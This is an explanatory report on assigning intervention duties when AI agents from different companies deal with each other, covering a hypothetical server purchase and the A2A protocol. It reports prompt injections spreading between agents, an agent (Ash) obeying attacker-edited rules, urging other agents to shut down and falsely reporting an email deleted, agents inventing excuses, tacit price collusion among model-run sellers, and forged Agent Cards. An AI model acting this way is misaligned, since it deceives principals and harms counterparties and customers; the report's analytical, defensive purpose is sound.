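# Who intervenes when AI agents from different developers interact unsafely

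## The parties to an agent transaction and what it means to intervene

An AI agent is software, built around a large language model, that plans a course of action, carries it out through tools such as a web browser or a purchasing system, observes the result and adjusts. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and bargain with suppliers. When the agents of two companies deal with each other, a failure can arise that neither company can fully observe or stop on its own. One side's agent may agree to a purchase that nobody authorised, or pass on a malicious instruction it picked up elsewhere. Deciding who intervenes means deciding which organisation should notice such a failure while it is happening, which should stop it, and which should pay if nobody does. The candidates are the organisation that deploys the agent, the operator of the marketplace or network where agents meet,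 and the company that supplied the model or the agent. A fourth proposal would divide these responsibilities among them under common rules.

### The parties

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study prepared by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, divides an agent into three components. The model plans, a "harness" turns the model's outputs into actions and returns the results to it, and a "scaffold" adds tools, memory and access to other services. Different companies may supply these components, which matters for intervention because the harness can also contain the approval checkpoints, and whoever configures it decides when the agent must stop and wait for a person.

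An agent acts on the authority of a principal, which is a person or organisation. The deploying organisation puts the agent to work and sets its goals and permissions. In transactions between businesses, the principal and the deploying organisation are usually the same company. The vendor supplies the model or the finished agent. The platform is whoever runs the medium the agents share, such as a marketplace, message service or payment network. The counterparty is the agent on the other side of the transaction, or that agent's principal.

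One company often fills two of these roles. OpenAI offers ChatGPT subscribers "dots", personal assistants that take on continuing tasks. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), dots launched on OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra model, each with its own cloud computer. OpenAI is therefore both vendor and deploying organisation, and the subscriber is the principal. Rules for vendors and rules for deploying organisations would both apply to OpenAI. The two roles are separate when a business builds a customer-service agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Amazon's Bedrock Agents, though the division is less clear when suppliers send their own engineers to tailor the agent inside the customer's organisation, as some do. A platform can also fill two roles. Reid and colleagues treat a marketplace that enters its own agents as one more participant, but it still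 runs the medium on which its competitors trade.

### A purchase of servers

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchase that shows how these parties relate. A company wants server hardware and sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace, where several suppliers each have a selling agent. The company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. During the negotiations, which last a few days, someone at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the identity and access management system, the software that records what each user and program may do. The agent read its limit only at the start, so it misses the correction and closes the deal at a price above $10,000. Reid and colleagues give no exact price, so this report assumes $16,000 for illustration.

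That price is $6,000 over the limit in force and $4,000 under the limit the agent had read. The supplier's agent has no reason to hesitate, since the buyer's agent had authority to spend $16,000 when the talks began. The marketplace has no reason to hesitate either, unless it can read the buyer's current limit. The bargaining may have gone well. The problem came from a person's wrong figure and from software that checked its authority too early, and it involved both companies only once the supplier accepted.

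The vendors have no direct role in this transaction, but they may still influence it. Reid and colleagues expect counterparties to use the same few commercial models, so the buying and selling agents could share a vendor without either company knowing.

### Kinds of intervention

An intervention is an act during or just after a dealing that refuses, pauses, blocks, reverses or reports it. Testing an agent before release may prevent the same failure, but it is a different kind of work, and the organisation best placed to test need not be the one best placed to step in. The possible interventions, roughly in order of time, are these:

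| Intervention | What happens | In the server purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | An agent, or the organisation running it, declines to go ahead | The buyer's agent rereads its limit and turns down $16,000 |
| Ask a human | The agent stops until a person approves | The agent sends the final terms to a purchasing manager |
| Pause | Someone holds the dealing for a time without ending it | The marketplace waits a day before an order takes effect |
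| Block | Someone stops a message, a payment or a participant outright | The marketplace rejects the order |
| Revoke authority | The principal withdraws or cuts what the agent may do | The buyer lowers the limit to $10,000 |
| Reverse | The parties or the platform undo a completed deal | The supplier agrees to cancel, or the dispute process orders it |
| Warn others | Someone reports the failure to those it could affect | The buyer tells the vendor that its agent misses changes of limit |

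The order can vary because a principal can revoke authority at any time. In the server purchase, somebody at the buying company set a new limit before the agent had agreed to anything, but the intervention failed because the limit never reached the agent. The power to intervene is of little use without a working way to get the decision to the software.

Asking a human for approval is already an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an assistant that notices a price cut on a television its user has bought and starts a refund request "once you approve". Vladimir Keil, chief executive of Lio, a start-up that sells procurement agents, describes a similar process in an interview reported by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. At first, Lio's agent proposes a move in each round of a negotiation and a person confirms it. As customers come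 to trust the system, he says, they let it negotiate alone over purchases of thousands of dollars, then tens and even hundreds of thousands. Specialists stay involved in supplier contracts worth hundreds of millions. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but companies in general have a reason to remove human review where nothing has gone wrong yet, because it slows transactions.

A pause can be automatic, as with a circuit breaker, which slows or halts activity when some measured quantity crosses a threshold. According to an essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, AI laboratories already monitor agents with circuit breakers that call in a person, but such safeguards typically cover a single company's agents. Reid and colleagues also suggest a clearance period, a fixed delay before an agreement takes effect. That would suit the server purchase, where every measured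 quantity could look normal but a day's delay might let the buyer spot the mismatch.

Once the gap has closed, the buyer needs a reversal, which it cannot carry out alone. The supplier may have set stock aside, shipped the machines or committed its own subcontractors. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-boundary irreversibility", where recourse depends on the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or the courts, all of which move at human or legal speed.

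Warnings help later buyers more than the current one, and companies have little incentive to give them. Public databases of AI incidents record only harms that have become public, and Reid and colleagues expect firms to protect their reputations by not disclosing the subtler failures they discover internally.

### The duty to act and the liability for loss

A runtime duty is an obligation to watch or intervene while agents are operating, whereas liability determines who bears the loss afterwards. The two can fall on different parties. A marketplace's terms could oblige the operator to hold large orders for a day and still leave every loss with the buyer. The buyer might have to pay for the servers even though it had no power to withdraw once the supplier had accepted. Reid and colleagues likewise list obligations, dispute resolution and the allocation of liability as separate items for organisations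 to settle in an agreement.

A firm that breaches a duty may be liable, and the prospect of paying damages may lead firms to watch more closely, but neither is guaranteed. People could also dispute the size of the loss. The buyer in the example receives servers for its $16,000, so its loss might be the $6,000 above its limit, the cost of returning equipment it would not have chosen, or very little if the servers are worth the price.

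There is little use in placing the duty or the liability on the agent itself, because dismissal and damages do not deter software, and an operator can shut down one running copy and start another. Reid and colleagues therefore want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, including the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it. Finding that party after a failure requires attribution, which means tracing an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. In the server purchase, the buyer's records would show the changed limit and the marketplace's would show the accepted price, so someone would have to combine them to explain what happened.

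### Three settings

How an organisation can intervene depends on the rules it shares with the other party. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings according to the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It can inspect, pause or reconfigure any of them, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from. If the server buyer also ran the selling agent, its staff could cancel the order on both sides without asking anyone.

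Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under an agreed framework. An agreement layer contains the participants' contractual commitments, and an infrastructure layer contains the message formats, identity checks, shared logs and monitoring. The participants may write the agreement themselves, as states do in a trade treaty, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set the terms. Reid and colleagues compare the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries follow a common international framework. The server purchase falls under federated governance because the buyer governs one agent, the supplier governs the other, and the marketplace governs their interactions.

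An open environment has no common authority. The buyer's agent might find a seller's agent on the public web but be unable to establish which company is responsible for it. After a mistaken purchase, the buyer would have no marketplace dispute process and might be unable to identify anyone to sue. Reid and colleagues see two ways to operate under these conditions. An organisation can restrict its agent's tools and goals until the agent can do little damage, or it can let a more capable agent deal with others that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. They call the second approach "polycentric governance" and say that the identity registries and reputation systems it requires are largely immature.

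The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), states that the available controls, and who can use them, depend entirely on how much governance the agents share, not on their architecture or task. The server purchase suggests that this is slightly overstated. The buyer, supplier and marketplace share the same rules whether the agent checks its limit once or before every commitment, but the buyer's correction takes effect only if the agent checks before every commitment. Shared governance determines who can intervene across company boundaries, but whether some interventions work also depends on how each company builds its agent.

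A transaction can also move to a different setting midway. If the supplier's agent proposes continuing the talks on an outside message channel and the buyer's agent agrees, the marketplace operator can no longer see or pause the exchange, even if it had every power it needed to intervene before the move.

### How common such dealings are

Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026. Most agents they heard about either helped a company's own staff or handled narrow customer-facing tasks under strict guardrails. Deliberate coordination between agents was rare even inside a single organisation, with coding the main exception. In most of their examples of dealings between companies, only one side used an agent. Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart, within set limits, with human representatives of its suppliers. HappyRobot's agents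 negotiate freight rates for operators including DHL and Flexport, still mostly with people at the carriers. The consultations covered selected firms, so they don't establish how common these arrangements are overall.

Large companies already use AI agents at scale on one side of a deal. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators across more supplier deals than human teams could manage, and that the resulting terms are binding. Keil of Lio says that large companies previously did not bother to negotiate purchases below $50,000. An agent that handles a $16,000 server order may therefore not be replacing a human negotiator, and in that case nobody was watching such orders closely before.

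In consumer purchases, too, only the buyer has an agent so far. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had made live purchases from independent European merchants for cardholders of more than 30 banks and other card issuers. Those agents browsed the merchants' websites. Visa was still extending the system to payments between businesses.

The closest real counterpart to the server purchase took place in November 2026, at a Moscow conference held by the Russian bank Sber. *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* (Chugueva, 2026) reports that an agent for the fertiliser company PhosAgro bought 100 tons of reagent from an agent for India's Pharcos. Sber, a third party, ran GigaNetwork, the platform on which the two agents negotiated and executed the deal, worth about $322,596. But the deal was a showcase, and Sber's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin,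 gave an interview that week under the headline "Soon AI agents may become familiar parties to deals, especially in the corporate segment" (translated from Ведомости, *Скоро ИИ-агенты могут стать привычными участниками сделок, особенно в корпоративном сегменте*, 2026). *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a December research article from the software company Salesforce, likewise places a personal assistant that bargains with car dealers' agents in "the near future", and draws its evidence from simulations.

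Transactions between two agents may nonetheless be more common than companies realise. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents have begun to use customer-service systems, and no company can force the other side's agent to identify itself as one. A firm may already be dealing with software through a service it built and tested for human customers.

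## How dealings between agents from different companies go wrong

Dealings between agents can go wrong in at least five ways. The two sides may interpret a term differently. Malicious instructions may spread from one agent to the next. An agent may deceive or outbargain the other side. Sellers' agents may settle on high prices without agreeing to do so. Large numbers of agents may react the same way and disrupt a market.

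Who could intervene depends partly on whether one agent was at fault. If one was, the company that controls it can find the fault through testing and stop the agent. But when every agent behaves acceptably and the combination causes the harm, a company's tests of its own agent would not reveal the problem. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments. Many of these used only one vendor's models, which makes them a weaker guide to dealings between rival vendors' products.

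### A term that the two sides read differently

Suppose the server supplier's agent offers "three years' support included". The supplier's instructions define support as telephone advice, while the buyer's define it as a visit from an engineer. Each agent checks the phrase against its own instructions and accepts it. The marketplace records one order at one price, and nobody notices the mismatch until a server breaks down. Neither agent lied or exceeded its authority. The harm came from the combination of two different definitions, though either agent could have prevented it by spelling out the term.

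Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, observed mismatches of this kind in a live laboratory. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Kimi and Claude agents used separate chat servers, so agents that talked there always shared a model.

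Although the agents shared a model, they did not have the same understanding of their environment. An agent named Doug had learned to download research papers and passed its method to another, Mira. Doug's instructions relied on a browser, which Mira's machine lacked, and the archive responded to Mira's request with a test to check that the visitor was human. Mira noticed that the file it had received was only 1.9 kilobytes, too small for a paper, and the two agents worked out another method. They caught the mismatch because the download failed at once, whereas misreading a contract term produces no such immediate failure.

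In another case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to destroy an email containing a secret. Ash wiped the settings of its mail program and reported success, but the email was still on the provider's server. Ash later described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting a password "without authorization", although the person who supplied the password had asked for the deletion. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, so their cases don't measure how common the failures are.

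Structured messages can reduce misreading, but only of the terms they contain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where businesses' agents send formal proposals listing items, quantities and prices. Customers also want things such as parking or live music, which the agents have to settle in ordinary conversation.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

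A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so a sentence in a web page or message can act as a command. Attacks that use such text are called prompt injection. Shapira and colleagues regard prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems that developers cannot simply fix. According to Fortune (2026), the planted text can be invisible to a human reader.

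An attack can spread from one company to another. An attacker plants an instruction where one company's agent will read it. That agent acts on the instruction or repeats it in a message to a supplier. The supplier's agent treats the message as ordinary correspondence from a known customer and may pass the instruction on again. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls this a cascade, in which one bot's output becomes another's input.

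Moltbook provided the first large sample of such attempts. Simula Research Laboratory's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) covers 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 72 hours in late January 2026 and counts 506 prompt injections aimed at AI readers, about 2.2% of the items. One actor was behind 61% of what the report classes as API injection attempts and 86% of the manipulative content. Keane's student paper, *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), used a different classifier on a larger sample of 137,014 items and found injections in about 10% of them.

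Simula Research Laboratory concludes that manipulation between agents is effective, but these figures count planted instructions and don't show how many agents obeyed them. Some of the supposed agents were also people. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company joined the network disguised as a bot and found mostly spam and scams. Unlike the laboratory experiments, Moltbook did bring together agents with many different owners.

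*Agents of Chaos* documents an agent, Ash, that followed harmful instructions and then shared them with another agent. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules kept in an online document, which the researcher could still edit. Later edits led Ash to try to manipulate other agents into shutting down and to remove people from the chat server. Ash also sent the document's link to a second agent, Jarvis, without being told to. Both agents ran on the same model in the same laboratory, so the case does not show that the same instructions would work on agents from different vendors.

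Other agents in the study resisted. One decoded a disguised message that would have led its readers to spread it, and refused to publish it. After a researcher made the same request of Doug and Mira, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their file systems, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future. Agents share warnings through the same channels that carry malicious instructions, so a company that stopped its agent from sharing anything with other agents would also lose some protection.

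Agreement between agents can also be weak evidence that they are right. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They correctly rejected the claim after messaging the owner's chat account for confirmation. But the email listed that account as stolen, so a real impostor would have given the same answer. Each agent still took the other's verdict as support for its own.

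When an attacker's instruction passes from one agent to the next, the attacker is at fault, and each agent that obeys has a weakness its operator could test for. The connections between agents determine how far the attack reaches. A company at the end of the chain may never have dealt with the attacker, and may receive the instruction from a business partner it has good reason to trust.

### Deception and unequal bargaining

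An agent that deceives its counterparty is clearly at fault, but the damage depends on how well the other agent resists. Bansal and colleagues tested this with invented restaurants and building contractors. Customers' agents searched for a business, asked questions and paid, while some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. This text included fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors and prompt injection.

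Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no susceptibility to any of the manipulation tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. Injections often redirected every payment to the manipulative business when the model was GPT-4o, released in 2024, or either of two small open models from 2025. Fake credentials and reviews also won extra payments from the two open models. Bansal and colleagues compared models from several vendors but did not report a market in which different vendors' models dealt with each other.

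A principal can also lose without any deception. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings on an internal chat channel. The agents negotiated in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three more versions of the market in parallel, for four in total. In two of the four, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. The same seller sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when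 represented by Haiku.

The participants did not notice the difference. They rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model represent them once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the goods and prices that Haiku obtained. A company with a weaker agent might likewise see a series of reasonable-looking deals and have no reason to complain.

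The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on the price once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher initial asking prices. The agents also gave away information and made things up. One said in its opening post that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle. Another, arranging an afternoon with a colleague's dog, apologised for the delay, saying it had been moving house.

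Project Deal used one vendor's models and friendly colleagues, and Anthropic notes that the market was not especially adversarial. In that setting, the weaker side lost out because Haiku was matched against a stronger model, Opus. Haiku followed its instructions and Opus broke no rule, so each would have passed a test of its own conduct. Anthropic could detect the disadvantage only because it could compare the same people and goods across several markets, which a real buyer cannot do.

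### Prices that settle too high

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Each keeps its price high because it expects the others to match any cut. Lawyers and economists have worried for a decade that pricing software could reach this result on its own. Competition law generally requires an agreement, which may not exist in such cases.

Early experiments gave every seller the same software. In 2024, Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its long-run profit. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the instructions' wording affected how far they rose. In October 2026, Lee repeated the experiment with newer models, this time with models from four vendors in the same market (*Who Leads and Who Collects*, 2026).

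Lee's market has four firms, each selling one product that costs 1.00 to make. In each of 200 rounds the firms set their prices at the same moment. Each agent sees the last 20 rounds and its own short notes, but cannot send messages to the others. The competitive price is 1.33, the point at which no firm could gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist controlling all four products would charge 2.05. Lee measures collusion with an index:

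index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. To keep the price high, each firm has to forgo the extra profit it could make by undercutting the others. When all four firms charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round. If one firm cut its price to 1.50, it would earn 0.34 and each rival's profit would fall to 0.08.

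Lee used each vendor's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting and ran every combination 20 times. The results below are averages over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing by then.

| Models running the four firms | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
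| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Prices stayed high because the agents started high and stopped responding to most price cuts. Gemini's agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude's at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. The agents then followed each other down for about 30 rounds. After that, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini or Claude agent, the undercut agent lowered its own price in the next round only about one time in five. The index can also be negative when prices are too high. In the market with only GPT, prices often drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers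 stopped buying.

Mixing vendors did not reliably protect customers. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the index and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude together came closer to monopoly profits than either did alone. The market with all four models was much more competitive, but Lee tested seven mixtures, and no individual effect is statistically significant after correcting for that number. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Lee summarises, also found that pairs from different vendors colluded about as much as matched pairs. In their markets, external enforcement reduced collusion, but prohibiting it in the agents' instructions did not.

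Differences between agents other than their vendor may matter more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which collusion weakens when one agent is less patient than another, because the impatient agent cares more about the immediate profit from a price cut. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's set-up can determine whether prices stay high. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only summaries of past results, and revised a range of possible prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. The company deploying the agent normally chooses this set-up, so the vendor's model is only part of the cause.

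In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of an older kind of software in a real market. They looked at German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing became widely available in 2017. They had every station's prices from 2016 to 2018, but no record of which stations had bought the software. They therefore looked for stations that abruptly changed at least two of three things within four weeks: how often they changed prices, by how much, and how fast they responded to a rival.

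In areas with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, when both adopted the pricing software, but did not change when only one did. The increase began roughly a year after adoption. By then the stations had become quicker to match a rival's price cut, which made cutting pointless. Average margins did not change significantly at stations with no local competitor, so better demand forecasting is unlikely to fully explain the increase. The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern, because an earlier working paper by Assad put the increase at 28%. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) confirmed that margins rose only if every station in a two- or three-station market adopted the software.

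The petrol stations are the clearest case of harm that arises only from the combination, since one station's software had no measurable effect by itself. In Lee's markets, fault is also hard to assign to one seller. Gemini held the price up in mixed markets but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, whose agents priced slightly below it and won more customers. A rule that punished the firm with the highest price would miss the firms that gained most. The agents' notes might help an investigator, since some form of the word "collude" appeared in more than a fifth of those by Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and the word almost never appeared in GPT's notes, even as its prices climbed past the monopoly level.

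*Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which a marketplace and its sellers independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of shopping agents, without an agreement. A marketplace operator asked to intervene might be profiting from the exploitation.

### Many agents reacting alike

A market depends partly on participants disagreeing. If many buyers' agents respond to the same news in the same way, their orders arrive together, prices or stock levels change sharply, and the agents then react to the changes they caused. Automated trading moved American share prices in a similar way during the Flash Crash of 2010. The risk increases if companies on all sides rely on the same few commercial models, as Reid and colleagues expect.

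Copies of a model can behave very uniformly. All 220 Gemini firms in Lee's experiment opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 Claude firms at exactly 2.50. The GPT agents opened at varied prices but shared a rule of thumb: stay close to rivals and adjust when the gap grows too large. When all the firms in a market used GPT, prices therefore followed whichever firm had moved last. They drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 of 20 runs and fell below cost in two, though no agent had aimed at either result.

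Models from different vendors share some biases. All those that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and seldom taking the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If server buyers' agents behaved this way, suppliers would gain more from replying faster than from lowering their prices, and a single quick supplier could receive most of the orders on the marketplace.

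The same habit may explain why customers did worse with more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, but only 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads an agent to contact more unsuitable businesses, one of which is likely to answer first. In their static market, agents did not adapt to earlier results, so the experiment showed a shared bias but did not test whether it could set off a chain reaction.

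Two agents are enough to create a feedback loop. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and end each answer with a question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which vendors charge. Flux also set up a background task to check for new messages. Both agents did as asked, but neither had an instruction to stop, and their owner paid for the computing.

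To anyone checking one agent, it would look harmless to send a single message in that exchange, accept a single first offer, or move a single price towards a rival's. The damage comes when many agents do these things repeatedly. A vendor could reduce it by correcting a bias in its model, since every copy would change at once. Switching vendors would not help a buyer avoid the preference for first offers, because Bansal and colleagues found it in the models of every vendor they tested.

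## What agent protocols require of each side

An agent protocol is a shared set of message formats and rules that lets agents from different companies work together. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for one agent to give work to another. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, and that the project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

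The specification assigns duties with a fixed vocabulary. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. An agent that ignores a MUST does not conform to the protocol, but the specification sets no penalty. The wording would bind a company only through a contract or a marketplace's terms.

A2A has two roles. The client sends a request and the "server" carries it out. The specification also calls the server a "remote agent", which is clearer here because the goods on sale are servers. In the server purchase, the buyer's procurement agent is the client and the supplier's selling agent is the remote agent. The marketplace has no role of its own, though it could keep a catalogue of agents or run an agent that relays the messages. Unless it relays them, the two companies' agents exchange encrypted messages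 directly and the marketplace cannot read them. The model vendors have no role either, and as Ghumare points out, a client does not learn which model the remote agent uses.

### Finding the supplier and proving who is calling

The buyer's agent starts with the supplier's Agent Card, a file listing the remote agent's identity, skills, address and accepted login methods. Under the specification, "A2A Servers MUST make an Agent Card available". The card is usually at a fixed path on the supplier's website, but the buyer's agent can also find it in a catalogue or have the address set in advance.

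A forged card could send the order to a fraudster. Ghumare describes two attacks documented by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the card's descriptions contain a prompt injection. As a defence, suppliers MAY sign their cards, and clients "SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting an Agent Card". A buyer's agent can therefore trust an unsigned card and still conform to the protocol. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it. The buyer has to decide separately whether the key holder is a fit supplier.

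The buyer's agent then obtains credentials outside the protocol and includes them with each request. The supplier's agent "MUST authenticate every incoming request" and must check that the client has permission for each operation, under rules the supplier sets. The supplier's agent can confirm that a message came from the buyer's account and that the account may order hardware, but no standard field would show that the buyer had cut its limit to $10,000.

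The omission follows from A2A's design, which lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. The omission also protects the buyer in negotiation. A supplier's agent that could read the buyer's limit could push the price up towards it, much as the agent in Anthropic's Project Deal weakened its position by announcing its $100 budget.

The two companies could add a field for spending authority through an extension, which is an optional addition to the protocol. But the supplier's side controls whether the extension is compulsory, because its remote agent can mark it as required in its card and refuse clients that do not support it. If the client requests a version of the extension that the remote agent does not support, the remote agent SHOULD ignore the request and proceed, unless its own card requires the extension. A buyer that relied on an optional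 extension for protection could therefore find that the supplier's agent had proceeded without it.

### The task and its pauses

The buyer's agent sends a message describing the hardware it needs. The supplier's agent may answer directly or open a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier and a recorded state. A task marked "submitted" or "working" is under way, and one marked "input required" or "authorization required" is paused. The states "completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected" are final.

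The supplier's agent can use "rejected" to refuse an order. A2A requires it to refuse when credentials are missing or invalid, or when the client lacks permission, but does not require it to refuse a properly authenticated order that looks like a mistake.

The supplier's agent can use "input required" to ask for missing details. In the earlier example of "three years' support", it could pause the task until the buyer's agent confirmed the meaning, but only if the supplier's agent recognised that the phrase was ambiguous.

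The "Authorization required" state is for a task whose remote agent lacks the authority to take the next step, perhaps because it needs a login for another system or a person's approval for a destructive action. To pass the request to the client, the agent MUST put the task in this state and MUST include an explanation unless the parties have arranged otherwise. The client has a looser duty and "is expected to take action in some way", which could mean supplying the authority, contacting a person, or rejecting the request.

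These pauses can form a chain. Suppose the buyer's procurement agent is working for a purchasing assistant elsewhere in the company. When the supplier's agent requests authority, the procurement agent can pause its task and pass the request to the assistant, which can pass it to a manager. The manager's decision then has to get back to the supplier's agent.

None of this would have stopped the $16,000 order, because the mechanism works only when an agent detects that it lacks authority, and the buyer's agent did not.

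Even when a manager approves something, version 1.0 does not define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on agent identity and discovery, reproduces a working draft of the specification that makes this gap explicit. Under the draft, agents MUST NOT treat the pause as permission for any operation. They also must not assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task, unless the companies' software, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for that. If a manager approved $9,500 and the supplier then raised its price to $16,000, the protocol alone would not determine whether the approval still applied.

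A person supervising the exchange may also have an incomplete view of it. The buyer's agent can check the task repeatedly, keep a connection open for updates, or register a web address for notices. The specification requires the supplier's agent to try at least once to deliver each notice to a registered address. If the buyer's agent loses its connection, it may miss messages, so under the specification messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". A supplier that mentioned a noon deadline only in a status message could not assume that the buyer had received it. When the supplier's agent pauses to wait for authorization, it may resume work as soon as it has the credential, without waiting for another message from the buyer's agent. The buyer could believe that the task was still on hold while the supplier's agent was completing it.

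### What happens to a request to cancel

Suppose someone at the buying company notices on the second day that its agent is negotiating under the wrong limit. The company can send a cancellation request for the task. The supplier's agent MUST check that the requester has access to the task, and it then attempts to cancel, but "success is not guaranteed". It may stop and mark the task as cancelled, or it may return an error because the task has finished or cannot be cancelled at that stage. The specification sets no time limit for stopping.

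Once the task is complete, the buyer can no longer cancel it through A2A and can only seek a reversal. A2A does not define completion for a sale, so the supplier decides when that happens. One supplier's agent might complete the task when it accepts the price. Another might keep it open until the hardware ships, which would give the buyer more time to cancel through the protocol.

A task's "canceled" status does not prove that its effects are gone. The supplier's agent might stop after it has reserved stock or ordered parts. *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a proposed set of rules for organisations that switch between agent providers, would forbid a system from presenting a canceled task as undone without evidence that someone had reversed its effects.

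Only a requester with access to the task can cancel it through A2A. The marketplace, or a model vendor that had discovered a fault, could cancel the order this way only if the supplier's agent recognised it as an authorised client. The specification does not require a client that can cancel to do so when the transaction goes wrong.

The protocol's monitoring provisions are recommendations. Agents SHOULD log failed logins, refused permissions and suspicious requests, monitor for unusual patterns such as a burst of new tasks, and keep audit trails for sensitive operations. The server purchase might trigger no alarm, since it involves one task, a valid login and several days of ordinary negotiation. Each company keeps its own logs, and the protocol does not require companies to combine them after a failure.

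### How the Model Context Protocol differs

The buyer's agent also has to use its own company's systems, including the software that holds its spending limit. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. In the server purchase, the agent would use MCP to look up its limit and A2A to negotiate with the supplier.

The buyer's agent would therefore use MCP to reread the limit before accepting the price. A safer design would have the purchasing tool reject any order over the current limit, whatever figure the agent remembered. The buyer can build that check without the supplier's help, but using either protocol does not ensure that it has done so.

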